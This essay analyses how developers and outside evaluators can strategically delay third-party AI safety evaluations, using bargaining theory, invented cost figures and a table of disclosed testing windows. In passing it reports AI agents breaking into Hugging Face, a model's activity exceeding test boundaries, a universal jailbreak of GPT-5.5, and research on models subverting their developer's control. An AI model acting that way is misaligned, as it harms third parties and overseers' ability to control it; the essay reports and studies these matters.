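# Deterring strategic delay in third-party AI safety evaluations

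## What a third-party evaluation involves and where time is lost

A third-party evaluation is a safety assessment of an AI model, or of the safeguards around it, by an evaluator that is neither the model's developer nor the developer's customer. The developer is the company that builds the model and controls access to it. The evaluator may be a nonprofit, a private firm, a government institute or an expert appointed by a regulator. The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists specialised private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and government evaluators such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Most evaluations happen at the developer's invitation. Apollo Research (2026) reports that several companies have voluntarily granted access before release.

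Some writers define "third party" more narrowly. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) distinguish third parties from "second-party" contractors, arguing that trustworthy assessment benefits from a lack of commercial ties. Practice is less strict. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under the broader definition, a paid evaluator is still a third party as long as it is a separate body.

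Evaluators mostly look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, the ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, or a tendency to deceive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main methods. The quickest are automated question sets, which a second model marks against experts' answer keys. In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden string on a target computer. In red teaming, human experts probe the model freely. Uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Evaluators who test safeguards try to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Capability tests often need a separate "helpful-only" version that answers any request, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

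An evaluator may also work from the developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between assessments that confirm the developer's results, those that apply independent methods, and those that supply expertise the developer lacks. An evaluator reviewing the developer's methods can do little until it receives documents, while one running its own tests has to wait for access to the model.

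### Evaluation, audit and investigation

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. A yearly compliance audit covers a period that is largely over, and checks whether the company followed its safety protocol and kept the records it promised to keep. Those records don't change during the audit, and no product launch has to wait for it. When a model is evaluated before release, the developer may still be training it, and a launch is scheduled for when the evaluation ends.

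When a regulator investigates a model already on sale, it acts under statute, often on a suspicion, and the model stays on the market while the regulator waits for answers unless someone orders otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum leaves regulatory compliance assessments out of its account of third-party work, and RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) leaves out regulators and law enforcement. Regulatory investigations and third-party evaluations can overlap, however. A regulator may appoint an outside expert to test a model during an investigation, and that expert then depends on the developer for access much as any other evaluator does.

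### The stages, and how each side can lose time

Delay by developers is better documented than delay by evaluators. This may partly reflect who writes the papers, since staff at the evaluators METR and Apollo Research helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Most examples of delay by evaluators are possibilities that the process allows, not recorded cases.

**Contract and confidentiality.** The developer and evaluator usually negotiate a confidential agreement from scratch, covering scope, access and publication rights. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require the evaluator to keep its own results confidential and get written approval before publishing. A developer can delay this stage by weeks by sending its draft terms late. An evaluator can do the same by reopening a settled clause, for example to ask for a higher fee once the developer has announced a launch date. Economists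 call this hold-up, which means using another party's dependence on your cooperation to get better terms after that party has committed itself. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that shared standards would leave less to bargain over.

**Security checks.** Evaluators have to show that they can handle sensitive access before they get it. The AI Security Institute reports that it regularly runs penetration tests on its own systems, gives staff groups access on a need-to-know basis, and uses code names for each company and exercise. A demand for tighter controls is hard to dismiss as a pretext because the risk is real. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. A developer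 can therefore stall by presenting its requirements one at a time, each of them reasonable. The delay can also be innocent, since Charnock and colleagues note that the employees who know how to set up secure access may have no time to do it. The evaluator can also cause delay by leaving a security questionnaire unanswered or putting its staff forward for clearance late.

**Access to a usable model.** The evaluation window opens only at this step, when the evaluator first gets usable access to the model, and closes on the date the evaluator's findings are due. The AI Security Institute asks for the helpful-only version as well as the one the developer means to release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further on chosen examples. A login that offers none of these may not count as usable access.

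Even the right version can be nearly useless. Brundage and colleagues list software faults that appear only after hours of testing, unannounced substitution of weaker versions when servers are busy, and very low rate limits, which cap how many requests the evaluator may send in a given time. A hypothetical set of tests that needs 200,000 requests would take about a day and a half at 100 requests a minute, but about two weeks of running day and night at 10 a minute.

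Evaluators also lose time when the model changes, because an update during testing can invalidate earlier results. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled using an AI model and spot-checks, reports that Apollo Research received one checkpoint (a saved version of a model in development) of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, before the launch on 5 February. These dates don't indicate bad faith, since developers keep improving models until shortly before launch, and an evaluator that tested only the older checkpoint would have tested the wrong version.

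At this stage, the evaluator can cause delay by repeatedly asking for more access. Charnock and colleagues rank access from "black-box", where the evaluator sees only the model's outputs, to "white-box", where it can inspect the model's internal workings. Deeper access makes findings more reliable but increases the risk of leaks. An evaluator can thus refuse to call its access usable until it gets a feature that its planned tests do not need, and the parties will then disagree about which day the window opened.

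**Testing.** The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, standard tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and full red teaming or uplift studies can take several weeks. The Institute moves up a tier when the one below produces concerning or surprising results. An evaluator that wanted more time could move up without such a result, or keep asking for more runs. It could also assign staff late and spend the first week of the window building tests. Much of this delay is avoidable, because an evaluator can do what the Institute does and design, review and approve its experiments before it starts work on the model.

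During testing, the developer can delay the evaluation by answering questions slowly. When a model fails a task, the evaluator often cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability, standing instructions from the developer block the answer, or a server timed out. The developer can usually find out. This is private information, meaning facts that one party knows and that the other party or the regulator cannot readily check. An unanswered email therefore matters more than it would in most commercial projects, and the evaluator can seldom prove that the developer could have answered it easily.

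**Drafting.** Writing the report can take as long as running the tests. In the Institute's lightest tier, the tests take only a few days, but quality checks and reporting extend the evaluation to one or two weeks. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a proper report has to cover: the system under test, its tools and test software, the methods for drawing out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. The developer holds several of these facts and can delay the draft by not supplying them. The evaluator can also cause delay by writing slowly. Here too, the Institute prepares in advance, with a draft report in place before it starts work on the model.

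**The developer's review and redactions.** The developer's review catches factual errors and keeps trade secrets and instructions for misuse out of the published report. But the excerpts OpenAI has published make publication conditional on its written approval and contain no deadline for giving it. A developer in that position can keep a report from the public without rejecting it, by prolonging the review. An evaluator can also delay this stage by contesting every redaction or taking weeks over a short list of corrections.

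**Publication.** Findings often reach the public through a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks at launch. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards contain. A developer can withhold findings until public attention to the launch has faded, and an evaluator can delay a finished report while it prepares its own publicity. These delays need not affect the release decision if the developer had the findings in time, but they harm outsiders, who may not even know there was a delay. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how much time and access an outside evaluator had, and whether it was paid, because readers need those facts to judge an evaluation's value.

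### Two forms of strategic delay

Many delays at these stages could not reasonably be avoided. A delay is strategic when a party chooses it because it benefits from being late. Strategic delay takes two forms, which do different kinds of damage.

A party can shorten an evaluation by starting it late. If the developer gives access one week before launch instead of four and keeps the launch date, the findings still arrive on schedule but are less thorough. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, since they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A dangerous capability may then go unreported because nobody had time to find it. This tactic is mainly available to developers, who control both access and the launch, though an evaluator that staffs a project late also shortens its own testing time.

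A party can also postpone the result by dragging the work out, even if the tests are thorough. Evaluators can do this through repeated requests and slow drafting. Developers can do it too, most obviously when the model is already on sale and an adverse finding might force them to withdraw it.

The same act by a developer can shorten an evaluation or delay a launch, depending on whether there is a release gate, a rule that forbids release until a required evaluation is complete. Suppose a developer replaces the model version halfway through a four-week evaluation window, voiding two weeks of results. Without a gate, the launch goes ahead after the evaluator has had half the time it needed, whereas a gate holds the launch until the evaluator has repeated the lost work. Gates are far from universal. The Next Web reported that the US government's testing centre, which has testing agreements with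 Google, Microsoft and xAI, has no authority to delay or block a release.

### A running case

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the sums at stake. A developer has a yearly turnover of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, and earns $10 million in profit for each calendar day that a new model is on sale. A full evaluation needs 20 business days, which is also the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. The evaluator charges $2 million.

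Twenty business days make four weeks, or 28 calendar days. If the model is otherwise ready for sale, the developer forgoes $280 million of profit while it waits. The fee works out at $100,000 per business day of testing, and the developer earns five times the entire fee in a single day of sales. (The example treats profit from a day off sale as gone for good. A real developer might recover part of it later, unless a rival had taken the customers.)

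If there is no release gate and the developer opens access 15 business days late, the evaluator gets 5 of the 20 days it needs. The launch date does not move, and on these illustrative figures the developer loses nothing. If there is a gate and the evaluator takes 30 business days instead of 20, the launch slips by two calendar weeks and the developer forgoes a further $140 million, seventy times the fee.

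That last figure assumes that the model stays off sale until the evaluation is finished. Whether it does depends on the default rule, which determines what happens if the deadline passes first. Under automatic approval, the model would go on sale after four weeks, and the evaluator's extra ten days would cost the developer no sales. Under automatic refusal, the model would stay off the market, and each day of delay would cost the developer $10 million.

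## Who gains from delay

Whether a late evaluation helps or hurts a developer depends mainly on what happens to the model while the evaluation is unfinished. The developer may release it on schedule anyway, a release gate may hold it back, or customers may already be using it. The calculations below use illustrative probabilities and the running case's illustrative figures: $10 million of profit for each day the model is on sale, a full evaluation of 20 business days and a fee of $2 million.

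### No release gate and a fixed release date

A developer that hands over its model 15 business days late leaves the evaluator five days for testing and loses no sales. The late handover may also make the evaluator less likely to find a fault that would postpone the release. If a 30-day postponement costs $300 million and a full test has a 40% chance of leading to one, the full test has an expected cost of $120 million. A five-day test with a 10% chance has an expected cost of $30 million. The late handover therefore saves the developer an expected $90 million, or $6 million per business day of lateness.

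That figure is an average for a developer that does not know whether its model has the fault. Many developers will have a better idea from their own tests, and those whose models most need a full test gain the most from delay. Suppose half of all models have the fault, and a full test catches it 80% of the time while a short test catches it 20% of the time. The overall chances of finding a fault are still 40% and 10%, but a developer that knows its model is faulty gains $180 million from delay, while one that knows its model is sound gains nothing.

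The calculation also leaves out what an undetected fault might cost the developer after launch. Late access creates a 30% chance that the developer sells a model with a fault that the full test would have caught. If that fault would cost it more than $300 million in lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, delay loses the developer money on average, even without a gate. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no contract with the developer and may never be able to sue it, so a developer that expects to pay for only a small part of the damage still gains from delay.

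The evaluator has little to gain from delay here, since the launch goes ahead regardless.

### A release gate with a guaranteed window

Now suppose the model cannot go on sale until 20 business days after the evaluator gets usable access. If the model is otherwise ready, providing that access 15 business days late delays the launch by 21 calendar days and costs the developer $210 million on the illustrative figures. The developer gains nothing from the delay, because the evaluator still runs the full test and still has a 40% chance of finding the fault.

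Guaranteeing evaluators enough time matters as much as requiring an evaluation before launch. Without that guarantee, the developer could give evaluators access a week before launch, submit a report based on five days of work as the required evaluation, and keep its $90 million.

The guarantee gives the evaluator leverage over the developer. Each calendar day the evaluator takes beyond the window costs the developer $10 million, five times the evaluator's entire fee. The evaluator can benefit without abusing this leverage, because the developer now has its own reasons to answer emails quickly, raise rate limits and supply the right version of the model.

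The figure of $10 million a day assumes that an unreleased model earns nothing. In practice, a developer can use the model internally for research or writing code, which lowers the cost of waiting. A restriction on release does not prevent this internal use, so some of the danger remains. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has argued that a capable model with the wrong goals would already do harm during training or internal testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

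### A model already on sale

On the illustrative figures, if there is a 40% chance that the findings will end sales, each day of stalling is worth an expected $4 million to the developer. Stalling saves it $10 million a day in the 40% of cases where sales would have ended, and nothing in the other 60%, where sales would have continued anyway. A delay of 15 business days (21 calendar days) is worth $84 million. Because the launch has already happened, it can't put an end to the stalling, and a full year of delay would be worth $1.46 billion.

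Here too, gains vary widely around the average. A developer that is nearly certain of a bad result gains almost $10 million a day. One that expects a clean result gains almost nothing, and may want the findings out early to reassure its customers.

The way the evaluator is paid can add to the incentive to delay. On a fixed fee, the evaluator bears the cost of each extra day and wants to finish. If it bills by the day, at the illustrative rate of $100,000, it also gains from stalling, and neither party has a financial reason to end the work. Meanwhile, the people exposed to the model bear the risk and have no say in the arrangement.

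### Bargaining and the cost of waiting

Economists have a standard account of why power moves from one party to the other in this way. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who must agree how to divide a pie. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's proposal.

The players' discount factors, d1 and d2, are what a dollar received one round later is worth to each of them now. If player 2 rejects an offer, she becomes the proposer in the next round. Player 1 must therefore offer her d2 times what she would keep as proposer, and has no reason to offer more. When player 2 proposes, she must likewise offer player 1 d1 times what he would keep as proposer. Solving these two conditions gives player 1 a share of (1 − d2)/(1 − d1 × d2) when he proposes first. Patience affects the split far more than proposing first does. If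 player 1 values next round's dollar at 99 cents and player 2 values it at 90 cents, player 1 gets about 92% of the pie by proposing first. If the two values are swapped, he still proposes first but gets only about 9%.

Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed sum. This is closer to an evaluation, where each day of waiting has a set cost. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it gets everything the two are bargaining over. If it has the higher cost, it keeps only an amount equal to the other player's cost for one round. Under a gate, waiting costs the illustrative developer $10 million a day and the evaluator perhaps $100,000 a day in staff time, so the evaluator would get nearly everything. With no gate and a fixed launch date, the evaluator loses testing time while the contract is unsigned, and the developer loses nothing. The developer may even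 gain from the delay, which the model doesn't cover because it assigns both sides a cost of waiting.

This theory predicts no delay. The players know how much each would lose by waiting, so they can work out where the bargaining would end and settle in the first round. Those potential losses still determine who gets what. To explain real delays, economists had to add something to the model.

### Why bargainers really do delay

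*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds payoffs for each round without agreement, since the players keep dealing with each other while they disagree. It cites earlier models of wage bargaining in which a union can reject an offer and either strike or keep working at the old wage. With these payoffs, delay is possible even between rational players who have no private information, and how long it can last depends on what they can earn while they disagree.

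Delay is not always possible. In one of Busch and Wen's examples, where an agreement is worth 1 per round, one player can accept a loss of 0.2 during a round of disagreement so that the other receives 0.6. The player who benefits gains enough to make up the loss in its next offer, so more than one outcome is possible. When the loss is 1.1 and the benefit 0.9, the benefit is too small to cover the loss, and the players always agree at once. A rule-maker who wants to prevent delay therefore has to consider both what the parties earn before the evaluation is finished and what they would get from finishing it.

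Busch and Wen assume that the players together never do better by disagreeing than by agreeing. This assumption fails badly for a model that is already being sold. Finishing an evaluation that may end sales can leave the developer and the evaluator jointly worse off, because the benefit goes to the public. Better communication or a neutral mediator will not help much if both parties would rather not finish.

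The other addition is private information. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987), Admati and Perry let players choose how long to wait before making an offer. They found that a bargainer can use delay to signal its strength, and that this delay persists even when players can exchange offers very quickly.

Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extended the idea to a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. A seller who places a low value on it expects a large profit from a deal and so loses more by waiting than a seller who values it highly. Any seller can claim to value the object highly, but a long wait makes the claim credible. Both sides therefore begin by waiting, and each grows more pessimistic as the silence continues, since a partner with much to gain would already have made an offer. Eventually the less patient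 side makes an offer, and the timing reveals its valuation. The other side either accepts at once or waits longer to show that it is in a strong bargaining position, then makes a counter-offer, which the first side accepts. They trade whenever a trade would benefit both, but only after a costly delay.

This could happen if an evaluator under a release gate asks for the version of the model without refusals and the developer does not reply for two weeks. If the model is ready for sale, the delay costs the developer $140 million on the illustrative figures, so only a developer whose model is not ready, or which objects very strongly to the request, would stay silent that long. The evaluator learns that one of these is true and may reasonably drop the request. The delay is deliberate and wastes two weeks, but it does not mislead anyone.

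Without a gate, the evaluator can learn very little from the same two weeks of silence, because any developer can hold out that long. When a model is already on sale, the developer that fears the findings has the most to gain by stalling, so a long silence is stronger evidence of a faulty model than of a strong bargaining position.

These theories fit safety evaluations only in part. As they assume, the two sides lose very different amounts by waiting, and both have private information: the developer knows how ready its model is, and the evaluator knows how much time its tests really need. But the models of delay as a signal describe two people who trade once, for a price, and lose at a steady rate while they wait. Developers and evaluators meet again with every new model, often no money changes hands, and the loss from waiting can jump on the day the model becomes ready for sale. Cramton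 also warns that his equilibrium is only one of a continuum, so it shows one form that rational delay can take, but a regulator cannot use it to predict how long a delay will last.

### Hold-up

Hold-up can occur only when one party has made a commitment whose value it would lose by walking away, and the contract leaves a term unsettled that the other party can renegotiate. A developer under a release gate meets the first condition once it has announced a launch, and the second if its contract does not say when the evaluator must stop testing.

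Suppose that on day 18 of 20 the evaluator says it needs five more business days, but could manage without them for a higher fee. Those five days would delay sales by seven calendar days, which would cost the developer $70 million on the illustrative figures, or 35 times the fee. If the two sides settle on half that amount, the evaluator collects $35 million. The demand would leave the evaluator worse off only if it lost the fees from at least 18 later evaluations as a result. The threat of lost business may therefore be too weak to protect the developer, especially from an evaluator that doubts it will get much repeat work. The developer also can't easily tell an excuse from a real need, because evaluators extend their tests when early results worry them.

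METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but it could still use the pressure of a launch date to get deeper access or wider rights to publish. Many people would welcome that, even though another evaluator could use the same pressure to raise its fee.

Evaluators are also vulnerable, because one that has built tests for a particular model and turned down other work has little choice if the developer then offers less time than promised. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had already narrowed an assessment to fit a short window and then received less time than agreed, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The account doesn't show that OpenAI, the developer, did this on purpose, but SecureBio could not make up the lost time.

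### Where bargaining power comes from

The developer's power comes mainly from controlling access. Nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, and the developer can withdraw that cooperation as long as it is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

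The scarcity of evaluators gives them bargaining power only when developers need an evaluation. NPR reports an estimate that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and far fewer will be competent in any one specialty. But a developer that may launch without an evaluation can respond to a demanding evaluator by using a more accommodating one or none. Under a release gate, the shortage would help evaluators, because a developer three weeks from launch could not easily replace the one it had.

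Evaluators also depend on developers for computing. METR is funded mainly by donations, bars gifts from employees of frontier AI companies and says it has accepted no funding from the companies themselves. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. A company that withdrew them would damage much more than one assessment. METR has disclosed, according to NPR, that free use of AI products and work with nonpublic models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." The dependence may well deepen, because thorough tests of models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build and run, Axios reports.

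Evaluators can also have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them. SecureBio asks for-profit companies to cover its costs in some engagements but never accepts money that depends on the results. That protects it against a direct bribe, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company. A large firm would depend less on any single evaluation, but it may have other business with the company to protect. Anthropic gave the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, while a different part of Anthropic was already working with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

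Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming capability results can be good publicity for a developer because they make its model look powerful, and that developers can encourage such results through the access they give and the findings they feature. If he is right, a developer might give prompt access for a test of hacking skill but delay access for a test of its safeguards. An average delay across all tests would hide this difference.

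An evaluator's remaining power is to refuse a test, and the value of that power depends heavily on whether anyone hears about the refusal. With no gate, on the illustrative figures, an evaluator that privately declines a five-day test saves the developer the $2 million fee and $30 million of expected postponement, or $32 million in total. Refusal is a threat only if the evaluator can announce it and the announcement would cost the developer more than $32 million in lost trust. A confidentiality agreement can rule out such an announcement before bargaining begins.

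SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation when protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. If its access is insufficient, it can take the milder step of saying so in its public report. This may often be better than declining, since the evaluator keeps its findings and readers learn how far to trust them.

Bargaining theory also suggests caution about walking away. Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, found that being able to quit and sell elsewhere can leave a seller worse off. The threat to quit makes it harder for buyers who place a low value on the goods to prove it by responding slowly. Buyers who value the goods highly then no longer always accept immediately, which hurts the seller. The result applies only loosely to evaluations, which are not sales of goods, but an evaluator that leaves at the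 first long silence may never learn which developers had a genuine difficulty.

### Do the companies hold all the power?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Evaluators' own disclosures give his claim considerable support. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents running out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says it let each company leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, so the public would not learn of a company that had joined and then left. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It attributes the silent exit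 and the high bar to its need for good working relationships with companies, and it stands by its conclusions.

Yet the same report is hard to reconcile with the word "all". The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They had the right to approve the release of their own non-public information, but not the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, without asking permission, which removed one obvious opportunity to stall. In METR's early pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, confidentiality agreements barred METR from disclosing its findings outside the companies. If the companies could dictate the terms, it is not obvious why they would have given up so much.

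Developers probably wanted something only an independent evaluator could supply. Few people are persuaded by a developer's claim that its own model is safe, and an outside finding is more persuasive only if the evaluator was free to reach a different one. NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are expanding their outside testing after a series of incidents with their systems, and six AI companies have promised the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Developers also lack some of the expertise. SecureBio keeps a set of test questions private, so a developer cannot train its model on them or reproduce the test itself. These motives are inferences from what the companies have done, and a company may want only to appear well tested.

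Without a gate, the developer in the running case gives up $90 million, or nine days of profit, by allowing a full test, so doing so is worth it financially only if the added credibility is worth more than that. That could easily be true for a developer whose customers include banks or governments, provided that those customers can tell a 20-day evaluation from a five-day one, but often they can't. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the evaluators' industry group, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". When the length of a test isn't disclosed, a developer gets much the same credit for a short one, so its wish for credibility gives the evaluator hardly any leverage.

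Kokotajlo's claim is therefore close to the truth for voluntary testing before a fixed launch, but too strong for work like METR's report, which was not tied to a release and was valuable to the companies because METR was independent. His remedy is a legal mandate that requires third-party evaluations and sets how extensive they must be. If that mandate included a release gate and a guaranteed window but no limit on the evaluator's time, his claim would be false. On the illustrative figures, an evaluator with a $2 million fee could cost a developer $10 million for every day it chose to take.

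## How much time and what terms evaluators have been given

The public learns how long an outside evaluator had with a model only if the developer or the evaluator mentions it, usually in a system card or the evaluator's report. Every row of the table below except the last comes from miclchen's list of such mentions. The list is AI-compiled and only spot-checked, so any single entry is worth checking against the document it quotes before relying on it. The last row is the SecureBio case that NPR reported. The right-hand column converts each period into weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

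| Model and launch | Evaluator | Disclosed window | Business days (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
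| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before launch | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
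| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint on 24 January; no formal assessment | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 5 business days agreed, 4 received | 4 |

None of these windows reached 20 business days, and seven of the twelve with a known length lasted a working week or less. The five-day test in the running case is illustrative, but it is close to the time evaluators have had.

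The entries do not all measure the same thing. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 are the time it spent working. Its access began on 10 July, four weeks before the launch. It is unclear from public documents whether that access lasted until the day before launch, but if it did, METR had the model for exactly 20 business days. The UK Institute's seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the time between access and launch, so it could have tested the model for at most that long. For o3 and o4-mini, the two figures match if OpenAI was counting working days.

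### Where the figure of 20 business days comes from

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix describes a period of at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, states that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems".

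Neither is a legal minimum, and the qualifications leave a developer plenty of room to give evaluators less time. The word "most" exempts some methods, perhaps including sets of automated questions, which can run in days. A developer could also deny that its model is "substantially novel". Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic could reasonably call it an update. That argument would be harder to make for GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra.

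Even with those allowances, some evaluation periods look too short for serious work. The UK Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, enough time for little beyond its lightest tier of tests.

AEF-1 has had more effect on what evaluators disclose than on how much time they get. Evaluators adopt the standard for themselves, and it cannot make a developer give access earlier. SecureBio helped write it and still got only six business days with GPT-5.5 and four with GPT-6 Astra. But under its version of the standard, SecureBio publishes how long it had access, which model configurations it tested and how any shortage is likely to have affected its judgement of the risk. If other evaluators do the same, the record of their access will depend less on what developers choose to put in their system cards.

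### Assessments that ran short

SecureBio cut its GPT-6 Astra assessment to the essentials to fit the five business days it had agreed with OpenAI, but then received only four. Earlier, in April, it had to split its six business days with GPT-5.5 between two checkpoints.

Apollo Research received its second checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 eight business days before the launch, and it has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop. Anthropic printed that explanation in its system card, so readers know that an assessment is missing. They would not know this if Apollo had run its existing tests for a few days and reported that it found nothing alarming.

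The UK Institute needed only six hours of expert red teaming to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique for getting around the model's refusals across many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the weakness and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the Institute could not verify the final configuration, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. More time at the start would not have solved this problem, because an evaluation window that ends with the first round of findings leaves no time to test the repaired version that customers will use.

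Evaluators can also run short of time when no launch is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

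### Why the windows are short, and what they prove

Developers often finish a model late, so evaluators get the final version late. Anthropic described its arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround", and the GPT-5.5 jailbreak shows why a version from a month earlier may not be the right one to test. But late completion does not explain why some evaluators get no version until the last week. METR had a checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before launch, and outside red teamers worked with successive snapshots of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its release in May 2024. An evaluator with an early checkpoint can build its tests, find problems with its access and then repeat the important runs on the final version.

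Competition is a second reason for haste, unrelated to the evaluator. A full evaluation of 28 calendar days would take up 38% of the 73 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that added a full evaluation to the end of each such cycle would fall behind rivals that did not. Early checkpoints would help here too, because evaluators could do much of their work during training.

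Both explanations may be true of a developer that is also glad to avoid a thorough test. The table shows that windows have often been much shorter than the period that the Code and AEF-1 treat as normal, but proving that a developer shortened one on purpose would also take evidence of what the developer knew and could have done at the time.

The table is also not a fair sample, because miclchen included only evaluations with a stated or approximate duration, and many had none. The missing windows could be longer or shorter, since a developer has reason to publish a generous window and omit a short one, while an evaluator that felt rushed has reason to say so. The table is also little evidence that windows are shrinking, as METR already had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024.

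### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators, who would work inside each company with its internal systems. Anthropic brought in Accenture, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access".

OpenAI's first detailed statement was more modest. On 22 September, the company announced that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). It published its principles for the work the same day. It wants assessors to examine its safety cases (structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity), check whether staff followed the conditions in them, and test its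 safeguards against jailbreaks. Developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published its findings, and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*).

Giving a developer time to make repairs before publication is sensible when a report might teach readers how to misuse a model. But if the period has no fixed length, the developer could delay publication by leaving the repairs unfinished.

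A week later, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these is a minimum testing period. OpenAI has since cited the accord as a reason for its embedded assessments, saying it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

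OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The agreements differ a great deal in length, subject and how freely the assessors can publish.

**Apollo Research** is to send six people to OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 person-days, to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

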